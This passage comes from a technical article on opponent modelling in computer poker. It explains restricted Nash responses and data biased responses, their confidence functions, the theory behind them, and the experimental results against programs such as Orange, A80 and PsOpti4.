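The RNR for S1239 won 5 mb/h more from S1239 than the best response did, a small difference but larger than the match error. This couldn't happen against the model of S1239, but the real program differs from its model, and the best response probably lost a little by exploiting mistakes that only the model makes.

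The improvement was larger against other opponents. The RNRs won 36 of the 49 off-target pairings, tied one and lost 12. Seven of the losses were to CFR5, and the worst, by the response to A60, was 45 mb/h. Against S1239, the response to S1399 won only 6 mb/h less than the response to S1239 did, and the gap was the same when the two programs were swapped. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the restriction makes a response exploit only general weaknesses, which remain when the opponent changes slightly.

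The RNRs averaged between 43 and 78 mb/h against all eight opponents, and four of the seven beat CFR5's average of 56. These averages are inflated because one of the eight opponents was the program the response was built to beat. Without that program, all seven RNRs average less than CFR5 does against the same opponents. The response to A60 has the highest overall average, 78, but averages only 7 against the other seven opponents, where CFR5 averages 51. The three responses to S-programs fall short of CFR5 by just 2 to 4 mb/h, which is within the error of the PsOpti matches, so they may be level with it. The other four fall short by 15 to 47 mb/h. Restricting the response therefore removes most, but not all, of the loss against programs other than the target.

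Whether an RNR is worth using then depends on how often the opponent is its target. Suppose the opponent is the target with some probability and otherwise is equally likely to be any of the other seven programs. On these figures, the RNR for A60 does better than CFR5 if A60 is the opponent in more than 8% of matches. For the other RNRs, the threshold ranges from 5% to 31%, the highest being for PsOpti4. The thresholds for FBR strategies are much higher, from 20% for A60 to 80% for S2298.

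By the same calculation, the best response to A60 wins more on average than the RNR once A60 makes up more than about 23% of opponents. A limit of 100 mb/h may therefore be too cautious against a very weak target for a player who faces programs like these and cares only about average winnings. The limit makes more sense against an opponent who might adapt, because such an opponent could make a best response lose far more than it did in any of these matches.

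The matches don't test the limit of 100 mb/h, because none of the eight programs tries to find and exploit the weaknesses of an RNR. A worst result of −45 mb/h is therefore no evidence that an RNR's losses to a hostile opponent would stay within the limit. The limit also holds only in the abstract game. The set of opponents is narrow too. Johanson warns that the group's programs come mostly from two "insular" families, and recommends looking carefully at results against programs from outside.

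### The curves for PsOpti4 and A80

Johanson and colleagues also varied p from 0 to 1 for two of the targets and plotted each response's gain against the model and its exploitability, both measured in the abstract game. At p = 1, the best response to the PsOpti4 model gains about 250 mb/h but has an exploitability of over 7,000 mb/h, more than nine times what a player loses by folding every hand. The best response to A80 gains a little over 1,000 mb/h, with an exploitability of over 8,000 mb/h.

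Both curves bend sharply, and Johanson concluded that neither end is a good choice. Against A80, lowering p from 1 to 0.95 makes the response much less exploitable and only slightly reduces its gain, as lowering it to 0.99 did against PsOpti4.

Choosing at random between the best response and the equilibrium strategy would win far less from A80 than the RNR does at the same risk, as the bend in the A80 curve shows. The best response is exploitable for over 8,000 mb/h, so the player could use it for only about one hand in 80 while keeping the mixture's exploitability near 100 mb/h. Using CFR5 for the remaining hands, the player would win about 54 mb/h from A80 in full hold'em, while the RNR won 293. This estimate is rough because averaging the two exploitabilities can overstate the mixture's, but that would not explain such a large difference.

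The PsOpti4 curve needs more caution, because it shows gains against the model, not the program. In full hold'em the best response won 137 mb/h from PsOpti4, little more than half the gain the curve shows. An equilibrium strategy gains between 80 and 100 mb/h against the model, but CFR5 won only 36 from the program. The model evidently plays worse than PsOpti4. It calls wherever the data ran out, and it treats alike some hands that PsOpti4 can tell apart. For A80, the curve and the match both show a little over 1,000 mb/h. A player who chooses p from such a curve therefore knows the exploitability within the abstract game, but may win much less than the curve suggests.

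### Learning which response to use

In a tournament, a player may have responses to several known programs without knowing which of those programs, if any, resembles the current opponent. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four responses and let it learn during the match which one to use.

For the learning they used UCB1, an algorithm for the *multi-armed bandit* problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts, and has to divide the plays between finding out which machine pays best and playing that machine. Here, each response is a machine. UCB1 first uses every response once. After that, it always picks the response j with the highest value of

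x̄_j + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where x̄_j is the average result of response j so far, n_j is the number of hands it has played, and n is the total number of hands. The second term is large for responses that have played few hands, so UCB1 keeps trying each of them occasionally, even after bad results.

Luck makes the results of single hands unreliable, so Johanson gave UCB1 a corrected score called Showdown DIVAT instead of the chips won. This score compares the player's decisions with those of a simple fixed strategy holding the same cards, so a player gets no credit for a pot that anyone would have won with those cards. If the opponent folds without showing any cards, the score is the amount won. The correction introduces some bias, which Johanson accepted to reduce the noise.

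One team consisted of the FBR strategies for PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, and the other consisted of the RNRs for the same four programs. Both were compared with CFR5, which doesn't adapt. The two teams and CFR5 each played 50 duplicate matches of 1,000 hands against the four target programs, and against BluffBot and Monash, which weren't used to build the responses. Other developers had entered BluffBot and Monash in the 2006 competition, where they finished second and third in the event that ranks programs by total winnings.

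On average over the four targets, the FBR team won the most, followed by the RNR team and then CFR5. But the FBR team's lead came entirely from its results against A80. It did worse than CFR5 against PsOpti4, S1399 and S2298, even though it had the right response to each available. The RNR team did about as well as CFR5 against those three and much better against A80.

The earlier pairings explain most of this. The next table shows how much each team would win, in mb/h, if it used its four responses equally often and learned nothing.

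| Opponent | FBR strategies, used equally | RNRs, used equally | CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | −64 | 33 | 36 |
| A80 | 179 | 90 | 41 |
| S1399 | −37 | 65 | 68 |
| S2298 | −106 | 9 | 17 |

Without learning, the FBR strategies are ahead of CFR5 only against A80, and the RNRs are close to CFR5 against the other opponents. Learning improves on these figures only if UCB1 finds the right response quickly, and 1,000 hands are very few for that. If each response plays 250 hands at a standard deviation of 6,000 millibets, its average result has a standard error of about 380 mb/h. At 1,930 millibets, the lowest standard deviation that Johanson reports for the full DIVAT score, the error is still about 120 mb/h. With errors this large, UCB1 can identify a response that wins 1,048 mb/h against A80 while the other three lose, but it has little chance of distinguishing between RNRs that win 85 and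 31 mb/h against PsOpti4.

A team spends much of a short match playing the wrong responses, so its result depends heavily on how much those lose. The wrong FBR strategies can lose hundreds of millibets per hand. The wrong RNRs usually win a little, so the RNR team can experiment with little risk.

None of the responses was computed for BluffBot or Monash. The FBR team beat both programs, but by less than CFR5 did, while the RNR team beat each by more than CFR5 did. The RNR team loses little while experimenting, but this can't fully explain its results, since it would only keep the team from falling far behind. At least one of the RNRs must have beaten the unseen programs by more than CFR5 did. Johanson's explanation is that RNRs exploit more general flaws than best responses do. This fits how the restriction works, because an RNR departs from equilibrium play only where the model's mistakes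 justify the added risk. Large, frequent mistakes are more likely to justify that risk than rare quirks are, and programs by different developers are more likely to share them.

BluffBot and Monash could also be beaten by larger margins. In a separate test by Johanson, CFR8, a near-equilibrium program with eight classes per round, won 170 mb/h from BluffBot and 746 from Monash. The result therefore concerns unfamiliar opponents with large weaknesses, and it might not hold for stronger ones. In the first set of matches, every RNR lost to CFR5.

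Two unseen programs are a small sample, though the number of hands was reasonable. Each pairing played 50,000 duplicate hands, which implies an error of about 14 mb/h given a standard deviation of 1,600 millibets. The true error is probably larger because a learning team may use different responses on the two sides of the same cards, so luck cancels less well.

The RNR team also differed from CFR5 in two ways at once, in its strategies and in being able to choose among them, and Johanson and colleagues didn't report how a single RNR would have done against BluffBot or Monash. They also didn't add CFR5 to a team as a fifth choice, which Johanson suggests for coping with opponents that none of the responses suits. The group later returned to the idea with portfolios of responses computed before play.

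## How does a data biased response use the number of observations?

The parameter p in an RNR expresses how far the player trusts the whole model, but a model built by counting is more accurate in some places than in others. Every recorded hand passes through one of a few early decisions, so the counts there are large and the frequencies reliable. Later in the hand, the same data are spread over far more information sets, some with only a handful of observations. Where there are none, the model defaults to a call. Johanson and Bowling argued that no single p can represent these differences in accuracy. They pointed out that if a player could choose p separately for an information set the opponent had never reached, the right value would be 0.

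Data biased response (DBR) assigns each of the opponent's information sets I a probability, Pconf(I), that the opponent follows the model there. This probability depends on how many times the opponent acted at I in the data. A solver then computes an equilibrium of the game in which the opponent must follow the model with these probabilities and the player may use any strategy. The player's strategy in that equilibrium is the DBR.

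### A restriction at each decision

As before, m is the model and τ is the strategy that the opponent chooses freely. The restricted opponent takes action a at information set I with probability

ρ(I, a) = Pconf(I)·m(I, a) + (1 − Pconf(I))·τ(I, a)

Since τ(I, a) can be anything from 0 to 1, the opponent can take action a with any probability from Pconf(I)·m(I, a) to Pconf(I)·m(I, a) + 1 − Pconf(I). When Pconf(I) is 1, the opponent has to follow the model, and when it is 0, the model has no effect.

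Johanson and Bowling always set the confidence to 0 where they have no observations, so a DBR doesn't need to assume that the opponent calls there. The player instead prepares for the opponent's most damaging play. Johanson and Bowling describe this as "essentially" computing an equilibrium in those parts of the game. It is not exactly an equilibrium, because the hands the opponent holds there still depend on how the model plays earlier.

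The new rule limits the probability of each action at a decision. But Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2018), in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints*, note that a player's expected result isn't a linear function of those probabilities, because reaching the end of a hand involves multiplying several of them together. It is linear in the sequence form, and fortunately so is the restriction. Let r(I) be the probability that the opponent chooses all the earlier actions leading to I, and r(I, a) the probability that the opponent chooses those actions and then a. Multiplying the lower limit on ρ(I, a) by r(I) gives

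r(I, a) ≥ Pconf(I)·m(I, a)·r(I)

This inequality is linear because r(I, a) and r(I) are unknowns in the linear program, while Pconf(I) and m(I, a) are fixed numbers. Any plan that satisfies all these inequalities corresponds to some free strategy τ. Each lower bound in a DBR rises and falls with how often the opponent reaches I, whereas the lower bounds in the linear program for an RNR are fixed numbers.

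For large games, CFR again replaces the linear program. In *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) showed a general way for CFR to handle linear limits on the action probabilities at each information set separately. Their method treats the extreme points of the permitted range as the available actions. In a DBR, each extreme point is to follow the model with probability Pconf(I) and otherwise take one particular action.

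If the opponent's free part switches to action a, the opponent's result at that information set improves by 1 − Pconf(I) times the difference between the value of a and the value of the current free strategy. The solver can leave out the factor 1 − Pconf(I) because it is the same for every action there and CFR uses only the proportions between the totals. Li and Huang had to change only two lines of an existing solver to restrict the opponent in this way.

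### From counts to confidence

Johanson and Bowling tested four formulas for Pconf(I). Each includes a cap, Pmax, which plays a role similar to p in an RNR. In the table, n is the number of observations of the opponent at the information set.

| Function | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1-Step | 0 if n = 0, otherwise Pmax |
| 10-Step | 0 if n is below 10, otherwise Pmax |
| 0–10 Linear | Pmax × n/10 up to n = 10, then Pmax |
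| s-Curve | Pmax × n/(s + n) |

The constant s determines how slowly the curve rises, and the experiments used s = 1. The 1-Step function assigns the same confidence to one observation as to a thousand. Johanson and Bowling included it to distinguish the harm caused by assuming a call at unobserved information sets from the harm caused by unreliable frequencies at observed ones.

Suppose the opponent can either bet or check at two different points. At the first, the opponent bet in 54 of 90 observations, or 60%. At the second, there are only two observations, and the opponent bet both times. With Pmax = 1, the functions give the following confidence and leave the opponent these betting probabilities:

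| Function | Confidence, 90 observations | Betting probability | Confidence, 2 observations | Betting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Step | 1 | 60% | 1 | 100% |
| 10-Step | 1 | 60% | 0 | 0–100% |
| 0–10 Linear | 1 | 60% | 0.2 | 20–100% |
| 1-Curve | 0.989 | 59.3–60.4% | 0.667 | 66.7–100% |

The functions hardly differ at the first point. At the second, a player using the 1-Step function assumes that the opponent always bets, while one using the 10-Step function ignores the two observations.

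These ranges aren't confidence intervals. An opponent who bets half the time will bet twice in a row a quarter of the time, yet the 1-Curve rules that opponent out after two bets. The first point has the same problem to a lesser degree. A frequency of 60% from 90 observations has a standard error of about five percentage points, but the widest range in the table covers only about one. Lowering Pmax widens the ranges somewhat, even where data are plentiful. At a Pmax of 0.9, the 1-Curve allows betting probabilities from 53.4% to 64.4% at the first point. In the hold'em experiments, only the 1-Step function led to responses that overfitted the model.

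### Restricting decisions instead of whole hands

Even if the confidence is the same everywhere, a DBR differs from an RNR because the opponent in effect flips a new coin at every decision, rather than one coin for the whole hand. If the opponent makes three successive decisions in a hand, with a confidence of 0.9 at each, it follows the model at all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 in a DBR, compared with 0.9 in an RNR with p = 0.9.

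In one way, the DBR opponent has less freedom than the RNR opponent. Suppose the model never bets. The RNR opponent plays the entire hand freely 10% of the time, so it can bet at all three decisions in one hand out of ten. The DBR opponent has a separate 10% chance of being free at each decision, so it can bet at all three in only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of hands, and most of its departures from the model are isolated.

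A DBR player also draws different conclusions from the opponent's actions than an RNR player does. In the earlier example, the model always raises and then folds if the player raises back. The first raise was strong evidence that an RNR opponent was following the model, so the player could expect a fold with probability 10/11. In a DBR with a confidence of 0.5 at each decision, the first raise gives no information about the next coin flip, and the opponent folds with probability 1/2. The plain average, which was wrong for the RNR, is therefore correct here. Even after an action that the model never takes, which would reveal a free opponent in an RNR, a DBR opponent must still follow the model at each later decision with the probability set for that decision.

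Which restriction is more appropriate depends on how the model might be wrong. Flipping one coin for the whole hand suits the case Johanson and colleagues describe, in which the opponent is a new version of a familiar program. Flipping a separate coin at each decision suits a model whose entries contain separate errors, some of them large because there are few observations. Separate coins are a poor description of an opponent who has changed their whole style of play.

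The difference also makes the 1-Step function harder to use as a diagnostic. Moving from an RNR to a 1-Step DBR removes the assumed calls, but it also replaces the single coin with many, so a difference between their results can't be attributed entirely to the assumed calls.

### Why the ε-safe proof fails

Theorem 1 shows that an RNR is an ε-safe best response. Its proof splits the player's expected result into p times the result against the model and 1 − p times the result against the free opponent. Davis (2015) generalised the theorem by replacing the most damaging opponent with one who responds to the player by any given rule. Safety is then measured against that rule, but his proof still relies on the same split.

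With a separate coin at each decision, the split produces extra terms. For two successive decisions at a confidence of 0.9, the player faces:

- the model at both decisions, with weight 0.81
- the model first and the free strategy second, with weight 0.09
- the free strategy first and the model second, with weight 0.09
- the free strategy at both decisions, with weight 0.01

The two middle cases are hybrids of the model and the free strategy. The free strategy appears mostly in these hybrids, so the opponent may prefer one that works well in combination with the model to the one that would hurt the player most on its own. The proof also requires that, against the free opponent, any equally safe rival strategy does at least as well as the response. In a DBR, the rival may do worse against the hybrids.

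A small invented game shows that the theorem itself can fail, not just its proof. The opponent goes left or right twice, and the player chooses one of three options without seeing either move. According to the model, the opponent always goes left. The table gives the player's winnings.

| Player's option | Left twice | Once each way | Right twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | −10 |
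| B | 2 | −5 | −5 |

The value of the game is 0, because the player can always pass, and an opponent who goes once each way never loses. B gains 2 against the model and has an exploitability of 5. A gains 1 and has an exploitability of 10, so B is better on both measures.

With a confidence of 0.9 at each decision, the most damaging free strategy against either A or B is to go right both times. The opponent then goes left twice with probability 0.81, once each way with probability 0.18 and right twice with probability 0.01. A earns 0.81 − 0.10 = 0.71 and B earns 1.62 − 0.95 = 0.67, so the DBR is A. A's large loss when the opponent goes right twice has little effect because the restriction makes it so rare. In an RNR with p = 0.9, the free opponent can go right twice in a tenth of all games. A then earns −0.1 and B earns 1.3, so the RNR is B.

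A DBR earns, on average, at least the value of the modified game against any opponent whose action probabilities all lie within the permitted ranges. In the example, A earns at least 0.71 on average against every opponent who goes left at least 90% of the time at each decision. The modified game's value is never below the original game's, since restricting the opponent can't hurt the player. This guarantee doesn't cover opponents outside the ranges, so the DBR's exploitability has to be found with a separate best-response calculation. In one of Li and Huang's comparisons in Leduc hold'em, the highest exploitability of any response was 0.143 chips per hand at a constant confidence of 0.5, but 0.248 at 0.7, above their limit of 0.15.

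An exact RNR needs that separate calculation too, but it gains as much as possible for its risk. A DBR does this only in special cases. If the opponent never makes more than one decision, as in rock-paper-scissors, there are no hybrids, and a DBR with constant confidence is the same as an RNR.

### Robustness to a set of priors

Johanson and Bowling also justify the s-Curve using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian player starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might have, and updates it with each observation to get a *posterior*. If only one hand remains, the player should choose the strategy with the highest expected result under the posterior.

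A common prior for unknown probabilities is the *Dirichlet distribution*. It has one positive parameter α_a for each action a, which works like a number of imaginary observations of that action. The sum of the parameters is the prior's *strength*, written s here, and the prior's average probability for a is α_a/s. If the real data contain n observations at the information set, n_a of them of action a, updating just adds the real counts to the imaginary ones. The posterior average is therefore (n_a + α_a)/(n + s), which one can rewrite as

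(n_a + α_a)/(n + s) = [n/(s + n)]·(n_a/n) + [s/(s + n)]·(α_a/s)

This is the DBR formula with the observed frequency n_a/n as the model, the prior average α_a/s in place of the free strategy, and n/(s + n) as the confidence. This confidence is the s-Curve with Pmax = 1. If n is 0, only the prior average remains.

A player who trusts one particular prior can compute a best response to the posterior averages. Johanson and Bowling consider a player who has no basis for choosing one and wants a strategy that does well under any prior in some set F:

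choose σ to maximise the smallest value, over all priors f in F, of the expected result of σ given the data and f

The solution is a best response if F contains a single prior, and an equilibrium strategy if F contains every possible prior. Their theorem covers a case in between, where F contains all priors made up of independent Dirichlet distributions, one at each information set, each with strength at most s. The solution is then the DBR with Pconf(I) = n/(s + n).

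The proof shows that the worst-case prior and the restricted opponent have the same options:

1. Under any prior in F, the player's expected result in the next hand equals the result against one opponent strategy, which uses the posterior average at every information set.
2. If the prior has strength s everywhere, the identity above makes this a strategy that the restricted opponent could play, with the prior average as τ.
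3. Conversely, the restricted opponent's choice of τ corresponds to the prior with parameters α_a = s·τ(I, a). (Dirichlet parameters must be positive, so if τ never takes some action, a prior can only come arbitrarily close to it. The worst-case result stays the same.)
4. A weaker prior leaves the posterior average closer to the observed frequency. The restricted opponent can already produce that average by choosing a τ that leans towards the model, so weaker priors add nothing new.

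Maximising the worst case over priors and solving the restricted game are thus the same problem.

In the earlier example, s = 1 means that an adversary may add one imaginary observation at each information set and divide it between the actions. This turns 54 bets out of 90 into any frequency from 54/91 to 55/91, and two out of two into any frequency from 2/3 to 1.

The other functions can also be described as letting an adversary add imaginary observations, but the theorem doesn't cover them because the number added depends on the number of real observations. With Pmax = 1, the 0–10 Linear function lets the adversary bring each count up to ten, so two real observations come with eight imaginary ones. The 1-Step function, also with Pmax = 1, allows none after the first real observation. When Pmax is below 1, the adversary adds imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones, with at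 least one for every nine at Pmax = 0.9.

A strength of 1 is not very cautious. The uniform prior, which treats every possible division of probability as equally likely, has a parameter of 1 for each action, which gives a strength of 2 or 3 at a typical decision in limit poker. It therefore falls outside the set of priors that the 1-Curve covers. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022) describes an earlier Bayesian approach that set every parameter to 2, for a strength of 4 with two actions. That approach always divides the imaginary observations evenly, so the player doesn't have to prepare for the most damaging division.

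### What the independence assumption leaves out

With independent priors, a DBR can't use observations at one information set to learn about any other. A poker player who bets too often with a pair of kings will probably do the same with a pair of queens, but a DBR has to learn the two habits separately. This wastes data in an abstraction with millions of information sets. Li and Huang avoid some of the waste by pooling similar decisions. In Leduc hold'em, they estimate the opponent's tendencies in 12 groups, defined by the betting round, the strength of the hand and whether the opponent faces a bet.

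The first step of the proof also requires independence. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to bet at both of two successive decisions or at neither. The average betting probability is 1/2 at each decision, so a strategy built from those averages would bet twice in a quarter of hands, whereas the opponent does so in half. With independent priors the two figures agree, because the average of a product then equals the product of the averages.

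The assumption still allows the errors to combine in the worst way. The minimisation is over the priors for all information sets together, so the player prepares for an opponent whose unknown habits are damaging at every information set at once. This makes a DBR cautious where many counts are small, even if the errors are unlikely to coincide like this.

The theorem also assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed and that the data include the opponent's cards at each decision. In real poker, a player who folds usually keeps the cards hidden. Davis and colleagues point out that the work on both RNR and DBR assumed full observation even after a fold. If the cards are hidden, a bet could have been made at any of several information sets, and the posterior distributions at those sets are no longer independent.

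Davis and colleagues' alternative restricts the opponent's strategy using only what the player can see. For each public sequence of actions and each hand the player might hold, they calculate a confidence interval for how often the two occur together, and require the modelled opponent to stay within it. They add similar intervals for hands that end with both players showing their cards. Each restriction of the first kind involves many information sets, so CFR can't enforce it one decision at a time, as it does the restrictions in a DBR. Their solver penalizes the opponent for each violation and raises the penalty for as long as the violation continues.

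## What happens when the model rests on few or unrepresentative hands?

In 2009, Johanson and Bowling tested both methods on an opponent with one mild, known weakness. The opponent was a close relative of Orange, a program that had played in the First Man-Machine Poker Championship. They created it by solving a version of poker in which the winner of a pot receives 7% more than usual while the loser loses the usual amount. Because these payoffs make winning a pot worth more, the program is slightly too aggressive at ordinary poker. The best response within the abstraction wins 28 mb/h against it.

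Johanson and Bowling recorded between 100 and 1 million of Orange's hands with all cards visible and built models by counting. They then computed responses at the two extremes of p or Pmax and at seven values between 0.5 and 0.99. They also measured what each response gained against the real opponent, whereas the 2007 trade-off curves had plotted gains against the model.

### Winning from the model but not from Orange

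The first test used the best data available, 1 million hands of Orange against Probe, the player that never folds. As p rose, the RNR's gain against the model kept rising, but its gain against Orange began to fall markedly. The response had *overfitted*, meaning that it exploited chance patterns in the sample that were not part of Orange's usual play. Any gain against the model above 28 mb/h could only have come from errors in the model.

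None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which guarantees the largest gain against the model for a given exploitability. Past a certain p, the player took on more risk for gains against the model that did not carry over to the actual opponent. The 2007 RNRs may have avoided most of this problem because Johanson and colleagues kept the strategies' exploitability near 100 mb/h, well below the high end of the curve.

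Even a million hands leave most of the model with little or no data. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, count 3,624,290 information sets in an abstraction with five card classes per round. About 98% of them belong to the last betting round, where a player acts at most three times. Even if every hand reached that round, a million hands would provide, on average, less than one observation for each of its information sets.

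The 1-Step version of DBR omits the assumed calls but keeps the frequencies based on very few observations. It still overfitted, so wrong frequencies alone are enough to do harm.

The 10-Step version did not overfit, even at Pmax = 1. For the same Pmax, it differs from 1-Step only at information sets with one to nine observations, so 1-Step's overfitting must have come from relying on the model there. Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, likewise says that RNR tends to rely too heavily both on thinly observed parts of the model and on the behaviour assumed where there are no data.

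The response acts only on the errors in the frequencies that look profitable, so the ones that are too high and the ones that are too low don't cancel out. Suppose the pot holds four bets, and the player can bluff by betting one more with a hand that cannot win if called. The bluff pays if the opponent folds more than 20% of the time. The opponent really folds 15% of the time, so each bluff loses an average of a quarter of a bet.

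Three observations have a 39% chance of including at least one fold. The model then predicts that the opponent folds at least a third of the time, and a bluff appears to earn two thirds of a bet or more. In the other 61% of cases, the model predicts that the opponent never folds, which is also wrong, but the player correctly doesn't bluff. Over many such situations, the observed frequencies average out to the true 15%, but the player still loses money by bluffing wherever the sample contained a fold.

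After three observations, the 0–10 Linear function has a confidence of 0.3. If one of the three was a fold, the modelled opponent has to fold only 10% of the time, and a player preparing for that worst case doesn't bluff. The bluff looks profitable only if all three were folds, which happens about once in 300 samples. The 1-Curve has a confidence of 0.75 after three observations, so with one fold in three the opponent has to fold at least 25% of the time, and the player bluffs.

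Yet the 1-Curve and 0–10 Linear did not overfit to Orange either, even at Pmax = 1. Against this opponent, with a million hands, a modest discount for small counts was apparently enough to prevent overfitting. Johanson and Bowling report that DBR also performed better than RNR under these conditions, which suit RNR best.

The amounts involved were small. The published curves for 0–10 Linear are plotted on a scale from 2 to 20 mb/h, so even the best of these responses won well below the 28 mb/h available. Because the paper presents these results as graphs, the direction of each curve is much clearer than its exact height.

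### Fewer hands

When the model of Orange was built from fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the RNR response more exploitable and also reduced its gain, so the player did best by ignoring the model and staying at equilibrium. A model built from fewer hands has more gaps, so it relies more on the assumed calls. The graph of these results extends down to −120 mb/h, a heavy loss against a program that loses at most 28 mb/h through its own mistakes.

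A match in the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition lasted 3,000 hands. A program that started with no data and built its model by counting would spend the entire match in the range where RNR did harm.

Johanson and Bowling repeated the test for DBR with the 0–10 Linear function. With 100 or 1,000 hands, DBR gained very little more than equilibrium play, but it became only marginally more exploitable as long as Pmax was below 1. With larger samples, it gained more. A player using DBR therefore doesn't have to decide first whether the sample is large enough to use, as a player using RNR does.

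The exception at Pmax = 1 probably comes from the first decisions of a hand. Orange opens the betting in about 50 of 100 hands, which gives about ten observations for each of the five card classes. 0–10 Linear reaches full confidence at ten observations, so at Pmax = 1 the modelled opponent must follow the observed frequencies exactly at those decisions. But a frequency of 30% from ten observations has a standard error of more than 14 percentage points, so the real opponent could easily behave quite differently there.

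Only 0–10 Linear was tested this way, so it's unclear how the 1-Curve would have done with 100 hands. Johanson and Bowling also don't report how much the results varied between samples of the same size. This omission matters most for the smallest samples, because two sets of 100 hands can give very different models.

### Hands against the wrong partner

The third test also used 1 million hands, but Orange played them against itself. Johanson and Bowling found these data to be "of no use" for RNR, even though they describe exactly the situations Orange tends to reach. Johanson had already found the same for best responses to PsOpti4.

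Self-play again leaves gaps in the data, which the model fills by assuming that the opponent always calls. Such an opponent is easy to beat, so the unobserved parts of the game look the most profitable, which can lead the solver to steer play towards them. Probe fills many of these gaps by taking Orange through every part of the game that Orange's own choices allow.

The 0–10 Linear DBR produced useful responses from the self-play data, though it gained more with data from Probe. Where data are missing, a DBR assumes that the opponent plays the most damaging strategy instead of calling, so the solver gains nothing by steering play into those situations. The player can still profit from mistakes that appear in the data.

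DBR can cope with self-play data partly because the action frequencies in the data are sound. Orange plays one fixed strategy, so at any given information set it acts with the same probabilities whoever it plays against. A change of partner affects how often each information set appears in the data, which the confidence functions measure. If an opponent adjusted to each partner, the frequencies could be wrong for the player who later uses them even when the counts were large, and no function of the counts alone would detect the error.

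### A weaker opponent and a test in the real game

Bard and colleagues tested DBR again with an opponent built to assume, wrongly, that it gets an extra 25% of every pot it wins, instead of 7%. They gave DBR between 10,000 and 10 million hands against Probe, all with visible cards, and used the 0–10 Linear function. They report results in thousandths of a big blind, which equal millibets in limit hold'em.

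Bard and colleagues also tested how finely the model should distinguish the opponent's cards. A DBR can use separate abstractions for the player, the free part of the opponent and the model. They used 12 card classes per round for the player and the free part of the opponent, and tried 5, 8 and 12 for the model. They chose Pmax so that each response had an exploitability of 100 mb/h in the 12-class game. The opponent used 8 classes.

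With 10,000 or 100,000 hands, the 5-class model won the most, even though it grouped together some hands that the opponent played differently. The 8-class model caught up at 1 million hands and was ahead at 10 million. The 12-class model did poorly throughout. An abstraction with 8 classes has about 23.6 million information sets and one with 12 has about 118.7 million, so the same data provides far fewer observations per information set, on average, with 12 classes.

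This qualifies the 2009 result. DBR protects the player from sparse data by largely ignoring them, which is safe but wasteful. If the model groups similar hands together, more of its information sets reach ten observations, and the player can use evidence that DBR would otherwise largely ignore. All the winnings in this comparison were between 60 and 105 mb/h, so DBR can matter far more against a weak opponent than the Orange figures suggest.

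However, Bard and colleagues computed their RNRs from the opponent's actual strategy and used DBR wherever they had only observations, citing the overfitting found in 2009. The experiment therefore doesn't repeat the comparison between the two methods, and the evidence that RNR fails with small samples or self-play data in hold'em still comes mainly from the Orange experiments.

By 2014 researchers could also calculate a strategy's exploitability in full hold'em. An equilibrium strategy from a 5-class abstraction was exploitable for 317 mb/h in the full game, though it is almost unexploitable within the abstraction. The exploitability figures for Orange's opponents come from the abstract game, where most of the 0–10 Linear curves span only 250 mb/h. These figures are a fair way to compare the methods within that game, but they aren't limits on what a player could lose in real poker.

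Surprisingly, some responses that put weight on the model were less exploitable in the real game than the equilibrium strategy from the same abstraction. The effect was stronger for DBR than for RNR. Bard and colleagues didn't know why, and warned that it might be peculiar to their opponent. Johanson and others had earlier seen something similar in over-aggressive strategies. These results don't justify concluding that modelling an opponent makes a player safer in general.

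### When the opponent's cards stay hidden

In all of these tests, the player sees the opponent's cards in every recorded hand. Some real data sources do include this information. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) built DBRs from the logs of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, which contained at least 8.4 million hands with full card information for each of 13 programs. During a match, however, a player normally sees the opponent's cards only if the hand reaches a showdown.

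Discarding the hands without a showdown would bias the counts. The remaining data would contain no folds, so the model would never fold and the response would never bluff. The counts for earlier decisions would also be biased. Suppose an opponent holds a certain weak hand 100 times, betting 50 times and checking 50 times. If the opponent later folds 40 of the hands it bet and 20 of those it checked, the remaining data contain 10 bets and 30 checks. The model then bets 25% of the time, half the true rate.

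DBR does not protect against this error, because its confidence functions measure how much evidence there is at an information set without checking whether it is a fair sample. Forty observations get full confidence under 10-Step and 0–10 Linear, and collecting more hands makes the player more certain of the wrong frequency.

Davis and colleagues tested their alternative, which restricts the opponent using only what the player can see, in Leduc hold'em. The opponent they modelled played an equilibrium strategy from a coarse abstraction of the game, so it made mistakes in the full game. They collected hands with a player that never folds, like Probe, and varied the number of hands and the width of the confidence intervals.

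With 99% intervals, the response beat the equilibrium result after fewer than 100 hands on average, and did so in all ten runs after fewer than 200. Narrower intervals gave poor and erratic results with few hands but improved faster as the number of hands grew. Interval width controls the same trade-off as Pmax in a DBR, because a wider interval leaves the opponent more freedom. At every width, the winnings approached those of a best response as the number of hands increased.

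We can infer little about hold'em from these sample sizes, because even a coarse abstraction of it has millions of information sets. Davis and colleagues also measured winnings against the target, not exploitability, so the experiment shows that a player can learn from partly hidden hands, but not how much risk the resulting strategy carries. Their intervals were often slightly inconsistent with one another, so no opponent strategy could satisfy all of them. The solver capped the penalties for violations, which let it choose a strategy that slightly violates some of the intervals.

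## How should the confidence parameter be chosen before play?

The Orange experiments showed that a badly chosen p can leave an RNR player worse off than a player who ignores the model. Johanson and Bowling warned that p "must be chosen with care" but gave no procedure for doing so. It is usually more practical to treat p as a setting than to try to estimate it as a probability. The player can then judge each value by the gain and exploitability of the strategy it produces.

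### A probability or a price

In their 2025 paper, Milec and colleagues describe p as the player's belief that the opponent will follow the model. In their tic-tac-toe example, the opponent opens in the centre. A reply in any corner leads to a draw. Another reply loses to a perfect opponent but beats the modelled one, who later blunders. If a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the risky reply averages p − (1 − p), so it is better than the draw only when p is above 1/2. When the player moves first, opening in a corner is as safe as opening in the centre, and the modelled opponent responds badly to it, so the player should open in a corner whenever p is above 0.

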